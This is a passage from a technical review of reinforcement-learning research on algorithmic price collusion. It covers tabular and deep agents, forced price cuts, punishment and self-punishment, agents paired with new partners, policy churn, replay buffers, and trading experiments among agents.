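In the pricing game, too, the deviating agent's own table contributes to the loss. Calvano and colleagues noticed that an agent forced into a small price cut lowers its price further as soon as it regains control, even though its rival's last price was still high. They remark that it is tempting to say the agent takes part in its own punishment. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that pricing agents can sustain high prices through such self-punishment alone, with strategies that don't depend on the rival's actions.

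The size of the possible gain also shows that the partners' tables are irregular. Undercutting a partner that never reacted would, if done in every period, add about 0.035 to a profit of roughly 0.32 per period, or 11 percent. The median gain from the best plan is 16.2 percent, so in many pairs the plan must earn more than undercutting a passive partner would. It can do so only by leading the partner into states where the partner's table contains a price above the settled one. Partners typically respond to an unfamiliar state with a low price, but their tables contain enough exceptions for a well-informed opponent to exploit.

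### How much deterrence remains

These gains are hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' conclusion that even a smart opponent could hardly exploit the trained agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the two papers measure different things. They interpret the 0.2 percent loss as what an agent could gain by changing one move on the path and then following its own table. The grim-trigger player in the example would have no loss by that measure, even though a better plan exists.

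The 2020 paper partly supports this reading. It calculates the true Q-values by solving linear equations, and they are linear only if the agent's later moves are fixed. But a caption in the appendix by Calvano and colleagues defines the loss as the distance from a full best reply. If the caption is right, the two papers contradict each other, and the difference between 0.2 and 17.5 percent remains unexplained.

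Incomplete training accounts for part of the gain. The audit stopped training after a fixed two million periods and restarted play from a random state every 10,000 periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues never restarted play and waited until both policies had been stable for 100,000 periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs using the Calvano procedure, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent, and the one-period cut was unprofitable in all five. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

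The response to a price cut probably also mattered during training. An exploring agent usually tries a different price once and then goes back to following its table, so the cuts that agents experience mostly last one period. A response that makes these cuts unprofitable can steer agents away from undercutting while they learn, even if it would not stop an opponent that planned several periods ahead. This would explain why agents without memory, which cannot respond to a cut, end up with lower prices.

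Other work supports the idea that some pairs learn real deterrence. Ye (2025) trained Q-learners that could observe changes in demand and found that patient agents punished deviations effectively and returned to high prices abruptly. In a simpler market, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful Q-learners had learned the Pavlov strategy. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, calculated best replies to 1,000 trained policies. Some of the Q-learning policies kept colluding with an opponent that played a best reply to them, but the study found no evidence of credible threats, meaning punishments that are in the punisher's own interest to carry out.

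But high prices do not depend on deterrence in every pair. Den Boer and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs in their two-price game, where they could identify every equilibrium. Pavlov accounted for 41 percent of the final pairs, grim trigger for 2.4 percent and always defect for 3.6 percent. The remaining 53 percent or so were not in equilibrium. By the end, both sellers were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, which is far too often to be explained by the 43 percent of pairs that played Pavlov or grim trigger, the two equilibria that punish price cuts.

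The pricing game with 15 prices has similar cases. In the appendix by Calvano and colleagues, agents that remember two periods instead of one reach a profit gain of 57 percent, although a forced cut is unprofitable in only 44 percent of sessions. Each entry in these much larger tables gets only about 0.1 random updates, according to the paper's formula for random exploration. The results are almost the same when a third seller enters and leaves the market at random. In these versions, undercutting once would usually be profitable, yet the agents still charge well above the competitive price.

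### Partners from another training run

Even without a forced price, an agent can reach unfamiliar states because a new partner responds differently from the old one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen agents from separate runs and averaged their long-run prices over all 225 starting states. In 2,000 random pairings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4 percent of the new pairs priced below the competitive level. Luo and colleagues also observed that Q-learners trained independently can earn less than competitive profits when they are paired and stop learning.

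New pairs did no better when both agents' old pairs had settled on the same price, with an average index of 0.138. If that price was constant, a new pair that started there would stay there. But the new partners lack a shared route back to it from other states, because each agent learned its part of the route with its old partner.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that outside the region shaped by training, the tables behave like random ones. Two trained tables do fit together as badly as random ones, but they contain lower prices. Random tables would produce an average price of about 1.70, while an index of 0.134 corresponds to 1.53. Trained agents that fail to coordinate therefore charge about as much as they do after a forced cut. This suggests that the low price is their usual response to an unfamiliar state, whether it results from a price cut, a price increase or a new partner.

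The low price also helps explain the results of a test with scripted opponents. One opponent played grim trigger, starting at a cooperative price and staying there as long as the trained agent did not undercut it. But 1,577 of the 2,048 agents, or 77 percent, undercut it within four periods and never cooperated again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. A simpler explanation for much of the result is that the test began in an off-path state for most agents, and they responded with a low price as usual. Most pairs settle on unequal prices, a cycle, or a shared price different from the one in the test. In the 2020 experiment, 28 percent of sessions ended with both agents at the same constant price, and the most frequent of these prices accounted for about a fifth of those sessions, so any particular starting price would be on the path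 of only about one agent in twenty.

The agents did poorly against all nine scripted opponents. The average index was 0.155, ranging from 0.12 against a seller that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. A low price is profitable against the monopoly-price seller, since nothing the agent does can lower that seller's price, but against grim trigger it gives up lasting cooperation.

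In 2022, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn tested frozen agents with new partners in a version of the market with 20 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that these agents fell back to competitive prices on average, even though their training runs differed only in the random seed. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this overfitting to the training partner. When they let each agent see only its own last price, collusion survived the change of partner. Such an agent's next price depends only on its own last one, so its rival cannot lead it into an unfamiliar state, and any punishment in its policy must be self-punishment.

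### New partners that keep learning

Calvano and colleagues had paired agents with new partners in 2020 but let them continue to learn, without random exploration. The profit gain first fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. If both sellers charged the 1.53 that the frozen agents averaged, their profit gain would be about 22 percent, so the two experiments agree on how newly paired agents perform before they relearn. In the 2020 experiment, the agents then relearned to collude within tens of thousands of periods, less than a tenth as long as their original training, but did not quite reach their former profits. With exploration switched back on, their profit gain reached 84 percent, and forced cuts were again unprofitable in 93 percent of sessions.

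The low price is therefore temporary if the agents keep learning. But even 10,000 periods may be long for a seller that has to earn money in the meantime. Luo and colleagues equate that number with about three months of changing prices every 15 minutes. With a learning rate of 0.5, some of their rematched agents reached a profit gain of around 70 percent within this time.

They also rescaled the agents' stored values without changing which price ranked highest in any state, so the agents began with the same policy as before. The best strategies in their experiment still colluded less when the values were low than when they were high. A frozen test cannot detect this difference because its result depends only on the ranking of the prices. The size of the stored values matters once a new partner's behavior starts to change them.

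Human partners are even harder to predict. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* reports that prices varied greatly in markets with both people and algorithms because people chose very different strategies against the algorithms.

### How often the agents had visited these states

None of the tests on the 15-price grid covers only states that the agents never visited. A forced cut leads to states next to the path, which the agents met often during training. New partners and scripted opponents lead to states throughout the table, but random exploration had reached most of those too, usually while the rival was also pricing at random. The low price agents charge there could therefore come from early experience rather than from the starting values.

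Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that off-path entries either keep their starting values or reflect a handful of samples. Their experiment with finer price grids separates these cases better. They increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 but kept the same price range and two million training periods. Each table then had eight million entries, and an agent updated one entry per period, so at least three quarters must still have had their starting values at the end.

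The average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. On the two finest grids, the standard deviation across pairs was below 0.003, so nearly all 1,024 pairs ended up at the same price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the decline to exploration being spread more thinly over a larger table, which weakens coordination.

An index of 0.23 or 0.24 corresponds to a price of 1.58. If the agents started with the values that Calvano and colleagues used, this is the price that ranks highest in every untouched row. On the finest grids, then, the pairs may have stayed close to the default in their starting tables. Calvano and colleagues obtained a higher price, about 1.70, when they trained agents with 100 prices until their policies were stable. This suggests that two million periods were too few to move away from the default.

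## Experiments that put single deep agents in unfamiliar states

Training changes a deep network's response even in states the agent never visits, whereas most table entries on the finest price grids keep their starting values. Experiments with single agents show how good such responses are, because with no partner in the task, experimenters can score a response directly by the reward it earns.

### Small changes to a video game

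Witty and colleagues studied Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid, earns reward the first time it covers each segment, and loses when it touches one of five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network whose only input was the pixels of the last four frames. The researchers rebuilt the game so that they could change its state, then started the trained agent in situations that did not arise in its own play.

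Witty and colleagues created off-policy states, which some other policy would reach, in three ways. Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over partway through. The agent also took over from other trained agents that differed in network size or exploration. Finally, the agent played by itself for 100 to 900 steps, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then regained control. To create unreachable states, they edited the board before play began by removing or shifting enemies, adding a line segment, filling in up to four segments, or moving the player's starting position.

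The edited boards caused the worst failures. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though the change brought the player closer to completing the level. With segments filled in or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and many games ended before it had covered a single segment. These boards were not much harder to play, since agents trained on them from the beginning earned 77 percent of the normal reward with segments filled in and 90 percent with random starting positions.

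CD is a reachable state, so the takeovers are a closer comparison than the edited boards. Games lasted longer after takeovers and random moves than on edited boards, and the network overestimated its future reward by less. The tenfold drop is more relevant to inputs the rules don't allow.

Witty and colleagues also varied the training. Starting each training game with 50 random moves nearly doubled the reward after human takeovers and on the edited boards. Halving the fully connected layers helped somewhat. Performance in unfamiliar states was slightly worse when training continued until the reward stopped rising, an early sign that behavior outside the agent's usual path can depend on when training stops.

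### Taking over midway through another agent's run

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested agents only in states that other successful agents had reached. They trained 160 agents to move simulated robots, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four robot bodies. They recorded 200 runs by each agent, kept the 100 best and picked five states from each of those runs. Another agent then took over from each state and was counted as failing if the robot fell. The original agents almost never fell when they continued from these states, so staying upright was possible from nearly all of them.

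The table gives failure rates when both agents were trained with the same algorithm and differed only in their random seed. The original agents' own failure rates are in parentheses.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | PPO with robustness training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.9%) | 60.5% (0.6%) | 81.6% (3.9%) | 77.0% (0.1%) |
| Walker2d | 26.9% (0.8%) | 36.9% (0.3%) | 70.1% (0.0%) | 76.2% (0.6%) |
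| Hopper | 32.6% (0.4%) | 19.8% (0.5%) | 56.5% (0.9%) | 39.5% (0.0%) |
| Ant | 2.7% (0.6%) | 10.0% (1.1%) | 3.5% (1.0%) | 3.8% (1.3%) |

The Ant has four legs and rarely falls. Agents balance the other robots by holding the upper body in a particular posture, which differs between agents. An agent that takes over from another must first move the robot from a posture it has probably never seen into its own. Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six Humanoid agents visited and found that the six sets hardly overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm. Frozen pricing agents had a similar problem with partners from other training runs.

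Results varied widely around the averages. SAC on the Humanoid, for example, averaged 38 percent, with a spread of ±34 percentage points. Robustness training, which prepares agents for small errors in their observations, did not reliably help.

Lan and colleagues reduced the failures by restarting some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training. This cut SAC's failure rate to less than a third in most settings, without lowering its normal performance or requiring more training steps. The same method could restart a cooperating pair from an early round in which one agent had defected (CD). Both agents would then learn what defection leads to against their current partner, but late training would no longer leave out CD.

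### Cues that stop mattering

An agent can also lose a response it once had. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained PPO agents in a maze with two goals. At the start of each episode, the agent sees a green or purple signal and must later go to the goal of that color. Early in training, while the agent still wanders, it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location is enough to identify the right goal. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slide from one path to the other, and they could no longer choose the correct goal.

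A partner's last move can become redundant in a similar way. As long as the partner always cooperates, the agent loses no reward by ignoring that move. An agent that learned early in training to retaliate could later come to cooperate regardless of the partner's move, with no change in its reward. But nothing forces the network to stop using the move, so whether it does depends on how training proceeds.

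*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) compared the agent's action probabilities under the true signal with those under the opposite signal after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps. By 100,000 steps, agents trained on Q-values largely ignored the signal everywhere except at the start. Agents trained on advantages (the value of an action minus the average value the agent expects in that state) still used the signal throughout the maze.

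Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates at CC with probability 0.99, and cooperating is worth 40 and defecting 30, so the expected value is 39.9. After a cooperative move, training on Q-values multiplies the update by 40, and training on advantages multiplies it by 0.1. The two methods have the same average effect over many samples, because rare defections offset most of the larger Q-value updates. But in a batch without defections, the updates differ by a factor of 400. If learning at CC spreads to CD, an agent trained on advantages should keep more of the response to CD that it had when cooperation began. This is an inference from Suau's analysis, which covers only single agents.

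Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes this protection. When Suau added the rescaling, the agents again did poorly off their usual path. He used three small grid worlds designed to produce the problem, so the experiments do not show how common it is in larger tasks.

### Policy churn

A deep Q-network's preferred actions change constantly during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. Deep Q-learning keeps an older copy of the network for calculating targets, and they compared the two networks when the copy was exactly one update behind. They drew states from the replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience, and counted how many had a different highest-valued action in the two networks.

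Schaul and colleagues found that, averaged over 15 Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9 percent of states for one type of agent and 6 percent for another. At that rate, the first agent changes its preferred action in a typical state about a million times during training. They asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 percent of states, and the median answer was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 percent of states after the agent's score had stopped improving.

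Schaul and colleagues then tested possible causes of churn. It stayed high when they gave the agent duplicate actions, trained it on a fixed distribution of data, or replaced the moving targets of Q-learning with actual returns. It fell substantially under a method that widens the gaps between action values, and fell most when the network could learn only a linear function of fixed features. They conclude that churn requires both noisy updates and a nonlinear network, in which any update can affect every state.

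Much of this churn has no effect on performance. In Catch, a game small enough to calculate the optimal values, changes late in training were concentrated in states where several actions were equally good. The agent changed its preferred action less and less often in states where the choice mattered.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, define churn as a change in the network's output for states outside the current training batch. By the gradient-similarity rule, an update on one batch also shifts the values of other states, which they call value churn. The shifted values change which actions the policy prefers in those states, which is policy churn. The new actions then affect later targets, so the next update starts from altered values and an altered policy. Over many updates, the two kinds of churn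 can amplify each other.

Tang and Berseth also found churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC. PPO limits how much an update can change the policy, but only in states in the batch. If a batch contains only CC, nothing limits the change at CD. To reduce churn, they add a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a second batch of past states. If that second batch includes CD, the penalty would tend to preserve the agent's old response to defection, whether or not it still makes sense. If the second batch doesn't include CD, the response can still drift.

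*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) also uses churn, the difference between successive policies, to measure how unstable learning is.

### Does the response depend on when training stops?

These findings suggest that an agent's response to defection could keep changing while the agent continues to cooperate. Two copies of an agent whose training stopped a few updates apart might respond differently to defection. This is an inference, because the churn experiments used single agents, and Schaul and colleagues measured churn only in states the agent had visited, taken from the replay buffer.

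Suppose churn gives the preferred action at CD a 5 percent chance of switching between cooperating and defecting at each update, independently of earlier switches. After 20 updates, there would be a 44 percent chance that it differs from the original action. Real churn is less regular. In some Atari games, changes accumulated over many updates, but in others the policy differed little more after 100 updates than after one.

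Churn could be higher at CD than in visited states because the agent gets no feedback there to correct a change. It could also be lower, since Schaul and colleagues found in Catch that, other things being equal, states with more updates had more churn. Churn also depends on errors that keep changing the network. If two agents have stopped exploring, rewards are fixed, and the value of cooperating has converged, the errors at CC disappear and the network stops changing. In Pong, churn eventually declined when the agent had no random exploration. The response at CD is therefore more likely to drift in pairs that still explore or receive noisy rewards.

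Researchers could test this by saving the networks every few updates after cooperation has become stable, feeding CD to each saved network, and recording how strongly it prefers one action over the other. A forced-deviation test on the same networks would show whether any changes in that preference affect the defector's payoff.

A second test would be to copy one cooperating pair several times and continue training each copy with a different random seed. If all the copies kept cooperating but came to respond differently at CD, the differences would be due to noise in late training. Lowering the learning rate toward zero would show whether each pair's response settles, and whether the pairs settle on the same response.

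### Broader experience, larger networks and regularization

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues point out in *Explore-Go* (2024) that an agent that has found an optimal policy for one task would waste effort, and perhaps some of its network's capacity, by learning to act well elsewhere. Their method starts each training episode with a period of exploration, then trains the agent from wherever it ends up.

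Visiting more states is not enough if the agent learns inaccurate values there. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 200 versions of a four-room maze and tested them on 200 others with new combinations of doorways and goals. One method explored throughout training and covered more states and actions than Explore-Go, but it learned less accurate values and did worse on the new mazes. The agents could not reach the test mazes during training, but early visits to CD against a random partner also leave an agent with inaccurate values.

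The evidence on network size is mixed. Smaller layers helped in Amidar, and Tang and Berseth found that larger PPO networks churned more. A PPO network four times as wide scored 4,831 on the Humanoid with their penalty and 2,998 without it, but that comparison measures ordinary performance and does not include unfamiliar states.

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) provides a more direct test, in which a simulated ant in a maze trained only on goals up to 3 units away. When the goals were farther away, 4-layer networks reached only the nearest one, at 4 units. 16-layer networks did moderately well, and 64-layer networks sometimes reached the most distant goal. These agents used a self-supervised method called CRL. In a separate comparison on standard tasks, versions of SAC and TD3 gained nothing from more than 4 layers, and some got worse. Adding layers therefore doesn't guarantee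 better behavior in unfamiliar states.

Regularization can also make separate training runs more alike. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) train two value networks in each run and make the policy more random in states where they disagree. Across 18 control tasks, this reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variance in reward. Hussing and colleagues define consistency only over states that the trained policies visit, so responses at CD could still differ. If the method also made behavior at CD more random, separate runs would agree there only because all their agents chose almost at random.

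### When a response counts as a mistake

A robot that falls or an agent that goes to the wrong goal has clearly made an error, but in a game, whether an action is a mistake depends on the partner's policy. In the earlier example with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.8, an agent whose Pavlov partner had just defected did better by retaliating. If the partner plays tit-for-tat instead, with the same state and payoffs, the agent should forgive, because cooperating restores mutual cooperation immediately and is worth 15, while no plan that starts by defecting earns more than 13.6.

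A response that lowers the agent's own payoff may still be useful as a threat. Retaliating against the tit-for-tat partner lowers the agent's payoff by at least 1.4, but if the agent never retaliated, a partner that learned this would do better to defect in every round. A single-agent test would count the 1.4 as a loss caused by poor generalization. It would not measure the effect on the partner's incentives, which can make retaliation worthwhile.

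## Forced defections in deep multi-agent agents

To measure how a deep agent's response affects its partner's incentives, researchers have to train agents together and then make one of them defect. Early deep agents rarely cooperated, so a forced defection had little to disrupt. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained selfish pairs on two games with the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. In Coins, a player earns a point for each coin it picks up, but the other player loses two points if the coin was their color. In a modified version of Pong, a player who scored earned one point and the opponent lost two. Selfish training led to defection in both games, across 100 training runs of Coins and 18 of Pong.

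Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore hand-coded retaliation and forgiveness. Their agent has a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, and it estimates how much its partner gains by departing from the cooperative one. When the partner's total gain passes a threshold, the agent defects just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then cooperates again. Two such agents averaged 63 points each in Coins, compared with 68 for agents trained to maximize their joint score and 2 for selfish agents. A version of grim trigger, which defected forever once the partner made any move the cooperative policy would not have made, also averaged 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, every departure from cooperation is a defection, but in a richer game many departures are harmless, and an agent has to distinguish them from harmful ones. Later experiments tested whether agents trained only on their own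 reward learn to do this.

### What a price cut earns against deep sellers

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained pairs of deep agents in Calvano and colleagues' pricing game. The agents used soft actor-critic, an algorithm with one network to estimate values and another to set prices. The pricing network outputs the average and spread of a distribution, from which the agent randomly draws its price. The agent can therefore charge any price in the allowed range and learn to explore more in some states than in others.

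In 100 training runs of 50,000 periods each, prices first fell toward the competitive level and then rose. Final profit gains ranged from 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30 percent, which corresponds to a price of about 1.56. Frick then froze the policies, removed their randomness and let each pair settle for 50 periods. For one period, Frick forced one seller to charge the price that maximized its immediate profit, then let both sellers follow their policies again. Frick tested each seller in turn, and the price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. When Frick repeated these unprofitable cuts for five periods, 83 percent of them remained unprofitable. With three sellers instead of two, the share fell to 30 percent.

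The 36 percent share of unprofitable cuts is weak evidence of punishment, because a cut can also be unprofitable when there is little to gain from it. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41 percent of cuts were unprofitable. The share fell to 29 percent at 30,000 periods as prices rose, then increased to 36 percent, although the confidence intervals for the last two figures overlap. Unprofitable cuts were somewhat more common in pairs with higher profits (a correlation of 0.20), so low prices cannot explain the whole result.

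A very small response is also enough to make such a cut unprofitable. By the market's formulas, a seller at 1.56 does best in the short run by cutting to about 1.51, which adds 0.0023 to a profit of 0.257. If it then returns to 1.56, its rival cancels the gain by charging 0.005 less for one period. When a rival's price drops from 1.56 to 1.51, the price that maximizes a seller's current profit falls by about 0.02, roughly four times the reduction needed to cancel the gain. A rival with no motive to punish would therefore pass the test. In many of the tests where the cut was profitable, the rival must have responded even less than that, or the cut must have led the pair to prices that favored the seller who made it.

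Frick emphasizes that profitable price cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, but this measure averages a one-period gain over 100 periods. Against a rival that never responds, the cut from 1.56 to 1.51 raises profit by 0.9 percent in one period, or about 0.009 percent on Frick's measure. The median gain in the tests was 0.003 percent, and a quarter of the gains were above 0.017 percent. These gains are roughly consistent with many rivals responding weakly or not at all. A seller could undercut such a rival in every period.

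As in the tabular tests, part of the loss after a forced cut can come from the deviating agent's own policy. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) controls for this with pairs of deep agents trained as traders. Each agent must sell a block of shares by a deadline, and every sale lowers the price for both. In 500 test episodes per pair, the experimenters forced one agent's first trade, and the other agent then sold faster than usual. They repeated the forced trade against an agent that kept to its undisturbed schedule. The deviating agent followed its own policy after the first trade in both cases, so the difference in its costs isolates the effect of the other agent's response. The experiment also compares the responding agent's costs, because if selling faster saves that agent money, its response can be explained without a motive to punish.

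### Small cuts, large cuts and two-period cycles

In the pairs where undercutting was unprofitable, both of Frick's sellers lowered their prices after the forced cut and then gradually raised them again. The sellers remember only one period, so they cannot track how long a punishment has lasted. Instead, after both have charged the same low price, each charges slightly more in the next period, until prices return to their original level. About 20 percent of the runs with profitable cuts showed the same pattern, but too weakly to deter the cut, and further training did not strengthen it.

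Frick examined one run by following the two policies from starting prices across the whole range. Prices settled at one of two attractors, a high price or one close to the competitive price. After a small deviation, prices returned to the high attractor, but after a large one they moved to the low attractor and stayed there. Each agent charged a low price when its rival's price was low and a high price when it was high. This is closer to retaliation than the behavior of tabular agents, which respond to price increases almost as they do to cuts. Other runs had one or two attractors, in different places, so the lasting cost of a large cut depends on the training run.

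The two-period cycles give a further clue to what the agents respond to. No pair cycled when left undisturbed, but about half of the sessions entered a small cycle of two periods after a deviation, which faded as prices returned to normal. A simple linear model, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Let *x* and *y* be the distances of the two sellers' prices from their usual level, and suppose that each seller's next price depends on its own last price with weight *a* and on its rival's with weight *b*:

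$$x' = a\,x + b\,y,\qquad y' = a\,y + b\,x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x'-y'=(a-b)(x-y)$$

If *b* is larger than *a*, the difference between the prices changes sign every period, so the sellers take turns being the cheaper one. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.6, if the first seller cuts its price by 0.10, the rival has the lower price in the next period, at 0.06 below normal. The first seller then has the lower price, at 0.037 below, followed by the rival again, at 0.023 below. This resembles two tit-for-tat players alternating defections, except that each response is weaker than the last. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the sellers would play exact tit-for-tat and the cycle would never fade. If both weights are positive, the cycles indicate that these agents respond more to their rival's last price than to their own.

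### Old experience in the replay buffer

Frick's agents had already seen the low prices that follow a large cut. Soft actor-critic trains on random samples from a replay buffer. Frick's buffer holds 100,000 experiences, twice as many as a run produces, so the agents never discard any. At the end of training, a fifth of each batch still comes from the first 10,000 periods, when prices were close to competitive. Because the agents take 128 samples per period, they use an experience from period 5,000 about 300 times and one from period 45,000 about 13 times.

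The agents always draw their prices with some randomness, so they experience small cuts from the usual price throughout training. Large cuts are common only early in training, and the stored experiences of them record how the rival priced at that time. This could explain the pattern in the run that Frick examined. The agents returned to high prices in situations where they had recent experience with a cooperative rival, but charged the low prices of early training where their experience was mostly old.

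Frick also observed that pairs who had learned to punish tended to keep punishing until identical experiences had filled the buffer. This suggests that the punishment lasts only while the agents keep training on the states where it occurs. But Frick gives no figures for this, and training on thousands of identical experiences might also disrupt a network in other ways. A direct test would continue training two copies of one pair, keeping some of the early experiences in one copy's buffer and deleting them from the other's.

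*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) found that larger replay buffers led to more collusion, although fewer runs converged. It also forced deviations on deep Q-learning sellers at two points in an episode. Sellers with unlimited stock colluded more than those with limited stock and responded more strongly to the deviations. Both findings fit the idea that old experience supports punishment, but neither isolates the effect of old experience.

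The starting weights probably mattered less. Frick set the value network's initial output to 10, far above the monopoly profit of 0.34 per period, to encourage exploration. The first updates therefore lowered the values of all prices together. After 50,000 updates on a buffer covering both high and low prices, little of this initial function probably remained in the states the tests reached.

### Sellers that do not respond

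Frick also tried PPO in this market. Its profit gain passed 80 percent within about 5,000 periods, but the agents charged high prices whatever their rival did. At that profit level, a seller could earn about 8 percent more in every period by undercutting such a rival. Frick considers the agents' failure to respond unsurprising, because on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the behavior of their current policy, tend to generalize worse.

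Shared parameters explain the high prices after a cut better than poor generalization does, since an agent that generalizes badly could just as well charge low or erratic prices. When an agent learns to charge more in the states it visits, the update also raises its prices in similar states, just as one of the four encodings made a policy cooperate equally in every state. But soft actor-critic networks share parameters too, so this effect alone cannot explain the difference between the algorithms.

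The training data probably explain the rest of the difference. PPO discards its experience after each round of updates, so once prices are high, it has few low-price states to learn from, and nothing stops the policy from setting high prices in those states too. Soft actor-critic keeps using old data to correct its prices in them. Its punishments fade when the buffer contains only identical experiences, which supports this explanation because its data then resemble PPO's. If the explanation is right, giving soft actor-critic a very short buffer should stop its prices from depending on the rival, and occasionally restarting PPO from low prices should make PPO's prices depend on the rival again.

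Unconditional high prices may also be temporary. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of PPO agents in the same market for 100,000 periods, with 20 runs per algorithm. The PPO agents' profit gain ended near zero, compared with about 10 percent for deep Q-learning and 60 percent for tabular Q-learning. A PPO agent that keeps exploring should eventually learn to undercut an unresponsive rival, which would lower prices. But these agents also chose from only 15 prices and had smaller networks than Frick's, so the longer training may not explain the difference.

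Deng and colleagues suggest that experience replay helps deep Q-learning avoid collusion because it breaks up the sequence of events an agent would need to settle on a high price. Frick's agents also used replay but still reached an average profit gain of 30 percent.

One experiment by Deng and colleagues amounts to a long deviation, although they did not force it. They froze trained tabular agents and let a deep agent learn to compete against them. The deep agents settled at a price of about 1.6, while the tabular agents kept charging about 1.8 against deep Q-learning and 1.75 against PPO. At prices of 1.6 and 1.8, the deep agent earns 0.363 per period, more than it would if both charged the monopoly price, and the tabular agent earns slightly less than the competitive profit. Yet in the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, nearly every tabular pair responded to a forced price cut by charging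 less. A learning opponent can try many prices until it finds one that the frozen agent does not punish, whereas a forced-deviation test uses only the price that the experimenter picked.

*Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also reports a lack of response as its main finding. Prices dropped sharply after a deviation in only two of 50 experiments. In the other 48, the agents did not adjust their prices, although following the cut would have protected their profits. Even a short-sighted seller would have responded, so the agents were neither punishing the deviation nor defending their own sales.

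### Cheating partners and thieves

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) designed a game in which cooperation takes more than one action. Four agents gather two kinds of food during the day and meet at a campfire at night. An agent earns 1 per step when it eats both kinds and 0.1 when it eats only one. The agents can pick up food and put it down, but the game has no trading action. Each agent trained with PPO and had its own network and a memory of earlier steps.

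In four of five training runs, the agents formed two pairs that traded food. The partners each put down half a unit, swapped cells, picked up the food there and stepped back. Garbus and Pollack then took control of one agent at a time and made it cheat its partner, either by taking back its own food once the partner had put some down or by trying to grab the partner's food without offering any. In every pair, the partner took back its offer before it lost anything.

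Random actions during training had almost certainly exposed the agents to failed trades of this kind. PPO samples its actions, and the training objective included a bonus for randomness. A trade requires four correct actions from each agent, so if each action had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 8 percent of trades would fail. The agents completed about 18 trades per episode, so they would see more than one failure in a typical episode. A partner that accidentally puts nothing down or picks its own food up again looks the same to the other agent as one that cheats.

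The response could also come from an older habit. For about 45,000 training iterations before trading began, the agents kept to themselves at the campfire. Garbus and Pollack expect selfish agents to learn first to avoid dropping food and to pick up any food they find, and an agent that takes back its own offer is doing just that. The withdrawal deprives the cheater of a trade worth about 4.5 points, but it also saves the agent that withdraws half a point, so it is ambiguous in the same way as defection at CD.

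Garbus and Pollack doubt that a half-point loss is enough to explain such consistent behavior, because it is small and comes later, when the agent runs out of food a few steps early. They think agents defend their food so strictly because this gives the partner a reason to offer something in return. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that the agent will take the food back.

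The agents defended themselves much less reliably against outsiders. When Garbus and Pollack made each agent interfere with the other pair's trades, the interfering agents stole food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the thief, and others would not start trading while an outsider stood next to them. Some stopped trading after the first theft. This is closer to punishment because the food was already gone, although stopping also protected them from further thefts. A pair might guard against one outsider and let another steal freely.

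Garbus and Pollack suggest that these differences depend on when each pair learned to trade. If one pair learned long before the other, the outsiders had a reason to steal in the meantime, and the traders had time to learn a defense. If both pairs learned at about the same time, the outsiders could soon trade with each other instead. Garbus and Pollack did not test this, but it fits the contrast with partners, who had many opportunities to cheat each other in every run. On this account, the agents respond consistently only to defections they often met in training.

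Changing partners had similarly erratic effects. When the usual partners could not enter the campfire area, some agents traded nearly the maximum amount with members of the other pair, some traded half a unit, and many did not trade at all. The agents had spent every night of training near these neighbors but had little experience trading with them.

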